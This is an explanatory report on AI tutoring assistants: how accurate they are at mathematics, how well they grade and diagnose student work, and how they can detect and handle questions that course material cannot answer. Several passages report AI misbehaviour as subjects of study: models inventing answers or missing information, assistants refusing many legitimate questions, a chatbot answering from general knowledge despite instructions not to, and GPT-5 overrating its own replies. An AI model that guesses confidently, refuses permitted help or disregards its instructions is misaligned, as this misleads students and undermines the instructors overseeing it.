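The note helped more than the solution, so comparing the student's work with the solution seems hard for a small model. In practice, another component would have to produce the note and would sometimes get it wrong. Petukhova and colleagues suggest building tutors from separate parts that solve the problem, check the student's work and write the reply. A designer can then use voting or a calculator in the solving part and test each part on its own.

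Even with both pieces of information, this version gave factually correct replies to fewer than half of the students who had made a mistake. Further training raised that share to 57%, partly by teaching the model not to copy wrong numbers from the problem or the student's work.

### How good current models are at mathematics

The best models are far better at mathematics than the ChatGPT of 2022. *MathArena* (2025) reports that recent models scored so high on GSM8K and MATH, two widely used sets of school-level problems, that these tests could largely no longer separate the best models. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which uses a difficult exam for top high-school students, no longer adds new models. Its best score had reached 98.13% by April 2026.

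Models soon improved at university mathematics too. The lower tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark launched in December 2024, cover advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems, and models at first solved about 2%. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that scores on the benchmark's harder fourth tier rose from about zero in April 2025 to 90% by the summer of 2026.

Proofs were less reliable at the start of 2026. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five leading models. The models did almost perfectly on topics with a standard procedure, such as differential equations, but worse in combinatorics and graph theory, where a proof often requires constructing a new example. In analysis, many proofs earned most of the marks but still had gaps.

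A leading model will almost always get a typical school or first-year calculation right, so voting among repeated solutions can remove few errors. Voting matters more for the small models that universities run on their own machines and for the fast, cheap models that companies choose to keep waiting times short.

### What a correct answer can hide

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, discuss a worked solution for tan 315° that reverses the signs in the fourth quadrant, making sine positive and cosine negative. Tangent is sine divided by cosine, so it is negative either way, and the final answer, −1, is still correct. A student who learned the rule from this solution would get sin 315° wrong, but voting on final answers or checking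 them with a calculator or answer key would not catch the error.

Every faulty hint that Pardos and Bhandari found had both wrong working and a wrong answer, which is why checking final answers worked so well in their study. But longer problems and proofs give a model more chances to reach the right result through wrong working.

When Zhang and colleagues asked a tutor based on GPT-4 to find the first wrong step in the tan 315° solution, it identified the false statement but called it step 3 instead of step 2. The benchmark counts steps from zero, so this may be only a difference in numbering. In a more serious case, the model solved a word problem correctly but placed the first error in someone else's solution at step 5, while a human annotator had placed it at step 2. A student who follows such advice may leave the original mistake in place.

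### Errors in diagnosing student work

Tutors sometimes reject correct work too. A reporter for The Hechinger Report entered a correct answer to an algebra problem with negative exponents, and an earlier version of Khanmigo marked it wrong. It accepted the answer only after she had typed it three times. A student who was less sure might have changed the answer.

Noticing a mistake and explaining it are separate abilities. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested small open models on 220 examples, each with one of 55 possible misconceptions. The best model identified the right misconception 54.5% of the time, while the model that was best at detecting mistakes did so at most 25.5% of the time. Larger models may do better, but even GPT-5 had difficulty locating mistakes in the study by Petukhova and colleagues. GPT-5 rated 96.2% of its own replies factually correct. Among those, it judged that 81%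 clearly located the student's mistake, while a specialised evaluator put the figure at 66%. The evaluator's rankings of replies were somewhat closer to people's than GPT-5's were.

Handwriting and diagrams are another source of error. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested 11 models from 2025 on 2,030 images of pupils' handwritten mathematics. All the models described pupils' work less accurately when it contained a mistake, and questions about whether the work was correct were the hardest. Redrawing the images neatly helped, but the models were still less accurate on incorrect work than on correct work.

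One reason is that the models tended to describe pupils' work as if it were correct. In one example, a pupil drew 12 squares where the correct number was nine, and the model reported nine. Across four of the models, about 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of incorrect work matched what pupils with correct solutions had done. A tutor that makes this error will praise work that needs correcting. Khan Academy avoids part of the problem by storing a text description of each graphic in its exercises, but it can't write one in advance for a student's own sketch.

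Newer models read handwriting well enough to grade many exams, though drawings remain difficult. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 grade a computer graphics exam. On 20 papers that he also graded, his total scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. Agreement was weakest on drawing questions. The model also sometimes gave credit for the right keywords when the student hadn't shown they understood the concept.

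Agreement between AI and human graders in mathematics varies widely. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), GPT-5 gave school maths answers the same score as human raters 83.9% of the time, mostly on a scale of 0 to 4. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested newer models on a university discrete mathematics exam that included proofs. The highest correlation with human total scores was only 0.58, but the study had just 28 students. A more generous prompt brought the models' marks closer to the human ones, so some of the disagreement was about how much credit to give rather than what was correct.

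Partly correct work is the hardest to mark. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports that when a human examiner gave partial credit, the AI gave exactly the same mark in 24.6% of cases in one round and 32.8% in the next. Tutors mostly see this kind of work because students tend to ask for help halfway through a problem.

A system can pass its less certain judgements to people. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, had GPT-5 grade the work of 342 students. They accepted a grade only if it gave enough credit and was close to what a statistical model predicted for that student on that item. With strict settings, the accepted grades were as accurate as human ones, but people still had to grade about 70% of the items. The filter flagged one strong student's work because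 of an unexpected sign error, but the teaching assistant had given marks for the later steps because they followed correctly from the wrong value. A tutor should also recognise when later steps are correct, and tell the student to fix the sign without suggesting that the method was wrong.

### Choosing a reply when several would do

Self-consistency works for final answers because software can group them. It can't easily group hints, since a student who has made a mistake might benefit equally from a question, a reminder of the rule or a simpler example. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, tested a way to choose among 32 candidate replies. A small model estimates how likely each teaching strategy is to be the one a teacher would use. Another model scores how well each reply fits each strategy. The system then picks the reply with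 the highest average score:

average score of reply y = Σ p(s) × u(y, s), summed over all strategies s

Here p(s) is the probability of strategy s, and u(y, s) is the score of reply y under that strategy. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a teacher would ask a guiding question and a 10% chance that they would give the student the solution. A well-chosen question scores 5 under the first strategy and 1 under the second, for a weighted average of 4.6. A vague reply scores 3 under both, so its average is 3, and the system chooses the question.

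Daheim and Gurevych also tried a cautious rule that chooses the reply with the best worst-case score. In this example it would choose the vague reply, because a worst score of 3 is better than 1. In the experiment, ordinary replies had an average quality score of 0.858. The cautious rule lowered the average to 0.809, while the averaging rule raised it to 0.892. The cautious rule did badly because the plausible strategies often included making generic remarks and telling the student the solution, and the rule favoured replies that suited those strategies.

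These conversations used simulated students and a tutor that already had the correct solution. The quality score came from a model that rates teaching, so a higher score doesn't mean the mathematics was more accurate.

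## How can an assistant decide that the material has no answer?

No current method reliably detects when the material has no answer. In a 2026 test, a model trained specifically to flag missing evidence did so for 66% of the questions that lacked it in one dataset and 75% in another. Models tend to guess when they lack an answer, and a passage on the right topic can seem to answer the question when it doesn't.

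### Why models guess

Guessing starts in the first stage of training. The model learns spelling because its patterns recur constantly in the training text, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after this stage is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A new deadline or exam rule is even harder, because it probably appears nowhere in the training text. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on invented concepts, calls it well established that models fabricate more about rarer concepts.

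Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one with the same knowledge that says "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose and improve their models, so models keep guessing.

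A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows this happening with real models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many more questions and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

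### How sure should an assistant be?

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − c(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
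|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The penalty is the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. It should depend on the harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues note that overestimating how much weight a lift can carry is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student study.

For an exam rule, a penalty of 9 or more seems reasonable. A student who wrongly believes that formula sheets are allowed may arrive without having memorized the formulas, while the instructor could have settled the question in one line. A model that guesses from other courses' rules is unlikely to be right 90% of the time. For a hint about why a program crashes, the penalty could be 1 or lower, because the student can test it within minutes. For an explanation of a concept, the penalty probably belongs in between, since a student may not discover the mistake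 until the exam.

The formula also holds only if abstaining does no harm. If a refusal loses the student *a* points, the threshold becomes (*c* − *a*) / (1 + *c*). With a loss of 3 points for a wrong answer and 1 for a refusal, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. This might apply to a student who is stuck the night before a deadline with nobody else to ask. If staff reply quickly, a refusal that sends the student to them has some value, and the threshold should rise.

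Estimating p is harder. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how the test would score wrong answers and abstentions. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than always replying "I don't know". SimpleQA includes obscure questions, so these scores are weak evidence of error rates on a typical course, but they do show that the models were overconfident.

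An assistant can estimate its confidence by generating two answers independently, and abstain if they disagree. With a penalty of 1, this method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models. When the researchers gave no scoring rule and measured only accuracy, it lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. A university that compared assistants on accuracy alone could therefore reject the safer one. Like voting, the method fails when the answers share an error, such as "one sheet, both sides".

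### When a relevant passage lacks the answer

An assistant that answers from course material can also check the passages it has found. The simplest test is a minimum relevance score, like the one in CourseChat. Suppose the minimum is 0.7, and a question about formula sheets retrieves the sentence "The final exam lasts two hours and covers lectures 1 to 10", which scores 0.85. The sentence passes, although it contains nothing about formula sheets.

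Another student, who doesn't know the word "variance", asks how to tell whether some numbers are spread out. The right passage from lecture 3 scores only 0.6, so the assistant refuses a question it could have answered. Lowering the minimum would help this student but let through even more passages that lack the answer.

A model can also judge whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) includes a prompt for this, in which the model is given a question and some documents and must label them "sufficient" or "insufficient". The model can do this before it drafts an answer, which can prevent a guess that a support check would otherwise have to catch. Designers should be careful about copying the prompt, because the definitions of its two labels are swapped.

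| Method | What it does | Effect on the formula sheet question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Tells the model to admit when the passages lack the answer | May prevent a guess | The model may guess anyway |
| Minimum relevance score | Discards passages that don't resemble the question | Lets it through, because the exam passage is similar | Rejects answerable questions in unusual wording |
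| Topic classifier | Turns away questions unrelated to the course | Lets it through, because exams are part of the course | Can't detect gaps within the course |
| Sufficiency judgement | Asks a model whether the passages contain enough to answer | Should prevent a guess | The model may mistake a related passage for an answer |
| Training for abstention | Rewards the model for declining when evidence is missing | Should prevent a guess | Can cause unnecessary refusals |

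None of these methods can show whether the material lacks the answer or the search missed it. In the CourseChat tests, searches with clearer wording often found evidence that the first search had missed, so it is worth searching again with a reworded question before refusing. Jill Watson tries up to four batches of passages. If the assistant still finds nothing, "I couldn't find this in the course material" is more accurate than "The course doesn't cover this".

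### Fixed rules in a French database course

Brisson and colleagues measured how often an ordinary search returns related passages but not the one the student needs. They collected 195 questions that 24 students asked over three weeks in a French course on dimensional modelling, a way of designing databases for business analysis. The instructor labelled each question with the kind of help it needed and the concept it involved. The researchers then checked whether the top 15 search results included the right kind of passage.

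They did in 62.6% of cases. The search found the required definition 89.1% of the time and the required explanation 58.2% of the time, but only three of the 21 comparisons. A student who asks how two kinds of key differ may get the definition of each kind but not the passage that compares them. A capable model could often work out the difference from the two definitions, so a missing comparison doesn't always make the question unanswerable.

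The course's assistant avoids this problem by deciding what it needs before it searches:

1. *Identify the task.* The software looks for words and sentence patterns that signal one of five tasks: define, explain, illustrate, compare, or name a concept from its description. Each signal is worth between two and five points, and a task needs at least three.
2. *Identify the concept.* It matches the question against a list of 43 course concepts, allowing for typing errors and shortened names.
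3. *Fetch the required passage.* "Qu'est-ce qu'une clé naturelle?" ("What is a natural key?") requires the definition of a natural key. The software finds it by its label. It also fetches the definition of "key" and adds a note to distinguish natural keys from business keys, because students often confuse them.
4. *Write or ask.* If the required passage exists, a language model writes the answer from it. Otherwise, the student sees the fixed message that invites them to rephrase.

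If the rules don't determine the task or the concept, the assistant uses a language model to choose. The researchers evaluated the rules alone and counted every undecided question as an abstention.

| Method | Coverage | Correct task and concept, when it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 32% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 18% |

The 73% figure measures how often the rules correctly identified what the student was asking. Nobody graded the answers themselves, so the assistant's error rate is unknown.

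The rules abstained on 133 messages. They were right to abstain on 37, which were outside the course's scope or purely social. The other 96 were questions about the course, about 60% of all such questions. Most of these errors involved requests for explanations, which made up 44% of the questions students asked. The rules relied on stock phrasing that students rarely used, so they recognized only 9% of these requests.

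The rules probably had higher precision because the questions they answered were easier. When the researchers used the rules first and Gemini for the rest, the combination performed slightly worse than Gemini alone, which means the rules made mistakes on questions that Gemini would have got right. The combination reduced calls to Gemini by about a third.

Brisson and colleagues argue that a refusal is safer than a misunderstanding, because a student can rephrase the question but may never notice that the assistant answered a different one. That is a good reason to accept some unnecessary refusals, but refusing 60% of questions about the course would be hard to justify.

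### Prompts and training

A prompt instruction is the easiest way to encourage abstention, but small changes to the prompt can undo its effect. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several prompts and training methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The search had found the necessary evidence for 296 questions and missed it for 204. An LLM judge scored the replies.

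| Model and method | Correct when the evidence was there | Flagged the gap when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, simple prompt | 69% | 76% |
| DeepSeek, SuRe prompt | 84% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B, simple prompt | 90% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, TrustAlign training | 11% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA training | 91% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE training | 92% | 66% |

SuRe is a prompting method that summarizes the evidence for candidate answers. It assumes that the evidence is sufficient, and with SuRe, DeepSeek almost stopped flagging gaps in the evidence, even though the prompt included an example of a refusal. A designer who tested only answerable questions would have seen an improvement from 69% to 84% and missed this problem.

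TrustAlign's training made the model refuse nearly everything, while ARENA's rewards did not account for missing evidence. GRACE trained its model on questions with and without sufficient evidence. In half the training examples, the researchers replaced the passage containing the answer with an unhelpful one. The model earned points for following the format, for correctly deciding whether the evidence was sufficient, and then for quoting the right evidence and answering correctly. When the evidence was insufficient, the model could still answer from general knowledge, but only with a warning.

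GRACE's effect depended on the model and the questions. On questions about research papers, it raised the share of gaps that Qwen3-4B flagged from 42% to 75%, but correct answers fell from 79% to 74%. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way and tested on HotpotQA, correct answers rose from 27% to 89%, but the share of gaps it flagged fell from 89% to 45%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

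A bare refusal gives the student little help. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model to refuse and also explain what is missing. One of their examples asks for the value of x² + y without defining y, so a helpful reply would point out that y is undefined. On unanswerable questions, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the gap. On answerable questions, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 point for refusing.

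Training raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused from 9.4% to 68.1%. It correctly identified the gap in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. The size of the penalty for unnecessary refusals made a large difference:

| Penalty for an unnecessary refusal | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
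| 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

When a question was answerable, a wrong answer earned 0 and a refusal earned −1. The training therefore encouraged the model to guess at solvable problems that were too hard for it, although a tutor should sometimes abstain on those too.

For many universities, a larger model with a good prompt would be simpler than training. Liang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 32B, a model about ten times the size, with five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable. It refused 66.2% of unanswerable questions, identified the gap in 60.1%, and unnecessarily refused only 15.0% of answerable ones. Training is more useful if a university can run only a small model. Neither training study used students' questions about a course, so a university would need to test either method on its own courses first.

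### Detecting a gap and answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that the two reasoning models it examined most closely, which reason at length before answering, were worse at noticing missing information than models that don't. It tested 20 models on a benchmark that combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the questions are maths problems from which the researchers deleted the background information, leaving only the final question.

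The two reasoning models, versions of DeepSeek R1 and s1 built on ordinary open models, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They also abstained less in maths and science. With more room to reason, s1 solved more problems but did not abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less. It often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct final answers during training pushes models towards definite replies. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, but a prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

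All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the results for OpenAI's o1 with different amounts of reasoning were mixed. The four models in the 2026 SimpleQA experiment are newer and were still overconfident, though they adjusted when told the penalty. That experiment didn't compare them with versions without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning still reduces abstention.

A model sometimes answers a question that has no valid answer, even though its internal activity differs from its activity on answerable questions. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 open models maths and code questions, some of which had no valid answer. One asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined because it requires division by zero, and a model answered 0. Given one impossible and one answerable question, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity,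 taken before the model wrote anything, correctly identified the impossible one about 94% of the time.

This signal was almost unrelated to the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. When Du and Hu strengthened it, some models pointed out the problem more often, which suggests that the signal was there but had too little influence on the reply. They limit this conclusion to questions that break a formal rule. A question about an exam rule that is missing from the material is different, because it has an answer that the assistant doesn't have.

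These findings are a reason for a tutoring assistant to decide whether the material is sufficient in a separate step from writing the reply. If one call to the model returns "insufficient", ordinary software can withhold the draft answer, so the assistant doesn't rely on the model to do so. The model can still be wrong about whether the material is sufficient.

### What to do after a "no"

The best response depends on why the answer is missing. If a student asks "When is it due?" in a course with three open assignments, the assistant needs to ask which one they mean. Brisson and colleagues found that many abstentions came from vague requests for explanations, and they suggest replacing the fixed message with a specific follow-up question. They haven't yet tested whether asking one works better than always attempting an answer.

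Rephrasing the question won't help with the formula sheet, because the material has no rule about it. A more useful reply would be: "The syllabus gives the exam's length and topics, but I couldn't find anything about formula sheets. Please ask the instructor."

An answer from general knowledge, labelled as such, suits the question about bootstrapping. GRACE formats these answers separately from those based on evidence, so an interface can easily label them. However, its training didn't reward the model for getting them right, so the label doesn't imply that anyone has checked them. The same approach would be risky for the question about the exam rule, because "many courses allow one sheet" could encourage the student to bring one.

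Passing the question to staff takes longer, but their reply can help other students. CertiQA, an assistant at the University of Hong Kong, uses this approach. In *Trustable and Continuous-Improving Question Answering System for Teaching and Learning*, Wei, Lee and colleagues describe its use in a 13-week engineering project course with 78 students. The assistant, based on GPT-4, answered from lecture slides, project materials and teaching assistants' replies from earlier years. It cited its sources when it found relevant material. If an answer had no citation, the student still saw it but could forward it to the instructor, who confirmed or corrected it. Each week, staff added the corrected answers to the collection so that the assistant could use them for similar questions.

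In the group channels, 65 of 443 answers (14.7%) had citations. Wei and colleagues checked those 65 and judged them all correct, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4.5%. They did not grade the other 378 answers, so the study doesn't show whether answers with citations were more accurate than those without.

The two instructors received seven emails, down from 37 in the previous semester, when the course had 54 students and no assistant. Adjusted for class size, that is a drop of 87%. Some of the work probably moved to the forwarded questions, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. The two semesters may also have differed in other ways.

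CertiQA also relies on students to forward doubtful answers. In the SAM study, no participant pointed out an error in the chat, so many wrong answers might never reach the instructor. An assistant could instead automatically forward questions for which it finds no evidence, at least those about exam rules or deadlines. Staff would also need to put an expiry date on some replies, because this year's answer about formula sheets could be wrong next year.

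### Strict or permissive?

Some commercial tutors let the instructor choose how closely answers must follow the course materials. OneTutor can be set to strict or flexible for each course, as Winter explains in the company's help page *Why does OneTutor sometimes answer beyond my course materials?* Winter recommends the strict setting for exam-focused courses, but warns that students will more often be told the answer isn't in the materials. The flexible setting can give fuller explanations, but they may include information that isn't in the materials.

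The best argument for a strict setting is that the course defines what counts as correct. Students learn the sample variance with n − 1 if that is what the exam requires, and they can check the cited slide. Instructors also know which documents the answers come from. But the setting works well only if the materials are fairly complete and the search can find what is in them.

Permissive settings make more sense when the slides are brief or students lack background knowledge. In the data science course that Shen and colleagues studied, GPT-4 answered conceptual posts correctly even when the search found nothing helpful. A strict assistant would have had to refuse those posts, and students would have lost good explanations. Newer models contain more knowledge of standard topics, which strengthens the case for letting them answer.

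A permissive setting is more dangerous for questions about logistics, where GPT-4 sometimes assumed requirements that the passages didn't mention. Even a more capable model couldn't know an instructor's unpublished rule.

A single setting for the whole course therefore works poorly. It would be better to require course evidence for rules, dates and assessment, and to allow general knowledge, labelled as such, for concepts. Some messages need both policies. If a student asks "What is bootstrapping, and will it be on the exam?", the assistant can give a labelled explanation of the method and refer the student to the instructor about the exam.

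## How is "no answer" tested?

A useful test of abstention mixes questions the course material can answer with questions it can't, and reports a separate score for each kind. A single overall score can favour an assistant that never declines. Results also depend on where the unanswerable questions come from, because a question about an unrelated subject is much easier to decline than one about an exam rule that the syllabus omits.

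### Where the questions come from

Here are five ways to get unanswerable questions for the statistics course:

| Method | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Collect real questions that the material doesn't cover | "Can we bring a formula sheet to the exam?" | How the assistant handles the gaps students actually run into |
| Write questions about things the syllabus omits | "Can I meet the instructor over Zoom?" | Whether it invents course rules |
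| Write near misses, which ask for a detail missing from a relevant passage | "How many questions are on the final?", when the syllabus gives only its length and topics | Whether it mistakes a related passage for an answer |
| Include a false premise | "How much is the second midterm worth?", when there is only one | Whether it corrects a student's mistake or builds on it |
| Delete the passage that answers an ordinary question | "When is problem set 2 due?", with the deadline removed | Whether its answer depended on the evidence |

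Real questions make the most realistic tests, but someone has to establish that the material doesn't answer them. An empty search result doesn't prove this. In the CourseChat tests, Shapiro and Lindemann recovered passages for 11 of 24 failed questions by expanding the search with words from the student's question. A test that labelled all 24 unanswerable would have penalised the assistant for answering some of them correctly.

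Near misses are hard for a model because related text makes it more likely to answer, even when the text doesn't contain the answer. Li and Iwata (2026), in *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection*, tested an assistant that answers from the syllabuses of 97 courses at a Japanese university. GPT-5.5 wrote 75 questions that the syllabuses could answer and 25 that they couldn't. When the assistant's small language model received no passages, it declined 70 of the 75 answerable questions, which was sensible because it had no source to answer from. On the unanswerable questions, it generally declined less often as the search gave it more passages, although none of them contained an answer. A test that pairs unanswerable questions with blank or unrelated text will therefore make an assistant look safer than it is.

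Software can write near-miss questions in bulk. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that extracts key phrases from a set of documents and finds recent news articles about them. A language model writes a question from each article. The software then searches the original documents for the passages closest to the question and keeps it only if none of those passages answers it. A statistics instructor could use a more advanced textbook instead of news articles.

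The same system also generates other kinds of unanswerable request, including false premises and vague questions such as "Is a pet allowed?", which doesn't specify a place. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests from each of two datasets and judged that 92% fitted their intended category. That is good enough for a first draft, but staff would still need to remove the other 8%.

Peng and colleagues (2024) rated false premises easy and vague questions hard for the models they tested. Vague questions were still a problem for the 13 open models tested in *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026). The models tended to choose one plausible meaning and answer that. A student with three open assignments who asks "When is it due?" could get a correct, well-cited deadline for the wrong assignment.

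Deleting the passage that answers a question gives the cleanest comparison, because the question stays the same and only the evidence changes. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by deleting the background information from maths problems. In a course, the tester has to delete every copy of the answer, since a deadline, for example, may also be on a slide. The method works best for facts that exist only within the course. If the tester deletes the definition of sample variance and the assistant still divides by n − 1, it may already know the definition. That is acceptable under a permissive policy, unless the assistant cites the deleted slide.

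### Five measures from 100 questions

Suppose a tester asks the statistics assistant 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, with these invented results:

| | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 66 | 6 | 8 | 80 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

This table counts every answer to an unanswerable question as an error, which suits a strict policy.

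| Measure | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of abstention | Share of unanswerable questions that the assistant declines | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Precision of abstention | Share of its refusals that are right | 14 / (14 + 8) | 64% |
| Unnecessary refusal rate | Share of answerable questions that it declines | 8 / 80 | 10% |
| Coverage | Share of all questions that it attempts | (72 + 6) / 100 | 78% |
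| Error rate among answers given | Share of its answers that are wrong or unsupported | (6 + 6) / 78 | 15% |

Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a tutor declines to answer, means little without the rate at which it refuses questions it could have answered. Unanswerable questions make up only a fifth of the test but account for half of this assistant's errors.

Precision, coverage and the error rate all depend on the mix of questions. If students asked 1,000 questions and only 50 (5%) were unanswerable, the same assistant would correctly decline 35 of those 50 and needlessly decline 95 of the other 950. Only 27% of its refusals would be right, compared with 64% in the test. The error rate among its answers would fall from 15% to about 10%.

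Recall and the unnecessary refusal rate wouldn't change, provided the questions were of similar difficulty, so they are better for comparing assistants. A university can work out the other figures from the mix of questions its own students ask.

### Marcel's 95 questions

*Marcel* (Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the few tests built from real student questions. Marcel is a chatbot at Marburg University in Germany that uses 249 pages of the university's website to answer applicants' questions about a master's programme in data science. It handles admissions, not teaching, but its questions resemble the logistics questions that a tutoring assistant gets.

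The researchers took 95 questions from emails that students had sent to support offices over six months. The web pages that Marcel searches contained answers to 76 of them. Staff knew the answers to the other 19, which included whether staff could check an application before the applicant paid the fee and whether someone whose visa was late could start a semester later.

The researchers ran each question three times and measured what they call selectivity, the share of outputs in which the model made the right choice between answering and declining:

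Selectivity = (1/N) Σᵢ [(1/M) Σⱼ 1(aᵢⱼ = yᵢ)]

N is the number of questions and M is the number of outputs per question, here three. The value of yᵢ is 1 if question i is answerable and 0 if it isn't, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if output j attempts an answer and 0 if it declines. The term 1(aᵢⱼ = yᵢ) is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. A model that declined the visa question twice and invented a rule once would score 2/3 on that question.

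Selectivity on the unanswerable questions is the same as recall of abstention. On the answerable questions, it is the share that the model attempts, so a wrong answer scores as well as a correct one. The paper reports the two groups separately. The last column of the table below combines them, weighted by number of questions, and the table also includes a hypothetical assistant that always answers.

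| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Unanswerable questions declined | Right choice on all 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 68% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ideal retrieval | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 75% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 91% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | 80% | 63% | 77% |

The university deployed the compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had a slightly worse combined score than an assistant that never declines. That would be a bad reason to switch, because an assistant that never declines would invent an answer to every visa question. Llama 3.1 8B declines too often. It scored 91% on unanswerable questions, but it also declined more than half of the questions it could have answered.

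The improvement from 68% to 93% with ideal retrieval should be interpreted with care. For an answerable question, ideal retrieval means giving the model exactly the pages that a person marked as relevant. The unanswerable questions had no such pages, so the model presumably received nothing, which would also explain why the paper gives no faithfulness score for that test. If so, the 93% is how often Gemma declines when it has no text to work from, and the gap between the two figures is how much more often it answers when given related pages. A real search engine would not reproduce this condition, because it cannot tell in advance which questions are unanswerable and return nothing for them.

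The sample is also small. A score of 68% is equivalent to 13 out of 19, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 85%. Running each question three times adds little precision, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Even if an assistant declined all 19 questions, its true rate of answering such questions could be as high as about 15%. The comparison between ordinary and ideal retrieval is somewhat more reliable than these ranges suggest, because both were tested on the same questions.

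To plan a larger test, a university can use this approximation for the 95% margin of error:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the expected rate and n is the number of questions. With p at 70%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 80 unanswerable questions, and a margin of 5 points requires about 320.

Deciding what counts as declining is also difficult. Trienes and colleagues had a language model sort replies into answers and non-answers by looking for phrases such as "I don't know". Real replies often mix the two. During a two-week trial with 27 users, one person asked Marcel what a module called "Basic Real Analysis" covers. Marcel replied that its documents didn't state this explicitly, then listed what such courses typically contain, although it had instructions to ignore its own knowledge. A grader with only two labels can't record both the admission and the list.

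### Two older kinds of test

*SYLLABUSQA* (Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan, 2024) is a much larger set of questions about course logistics. More than 200 paid writers based the questions on 63 real syllabuses from 12 universities. For each syllabus, a writer produced two questions of each of seven types, one of which was for unanswerable questions. Of the 5,078 questions, 720 can't be answered from the syllabus. For example, one question was whether a biology course had any prerequisites, which its syllabus didn't mention.

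The published scores are now mainly of historical interest. On the no-answer questions, GPT-4 with a document search tool scored 0.416, a version of Llama 2 trained on the dataset scored 0.787, and a human expert scored 0.720. These aren't abstention rates, because the scoring method uses GPT-4 to split each reply into separate facts and compare them with a reference answer, which for these questions is always "No/insufficient information".

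A helpful refusal can score poorly under that method because extra advice, such as telling the student to email the instructor, has no match in the reference. The trained Llama model had seen the exact reference phrase hundreds of times, which probably gave it an advantage. Fernandez and colleagues list unanswerable questions among the things their automatic grader handled incorrectly. The scores for GPT-4 and the human expert come from only a fifth of the test questions, about 31 of which had no answer.

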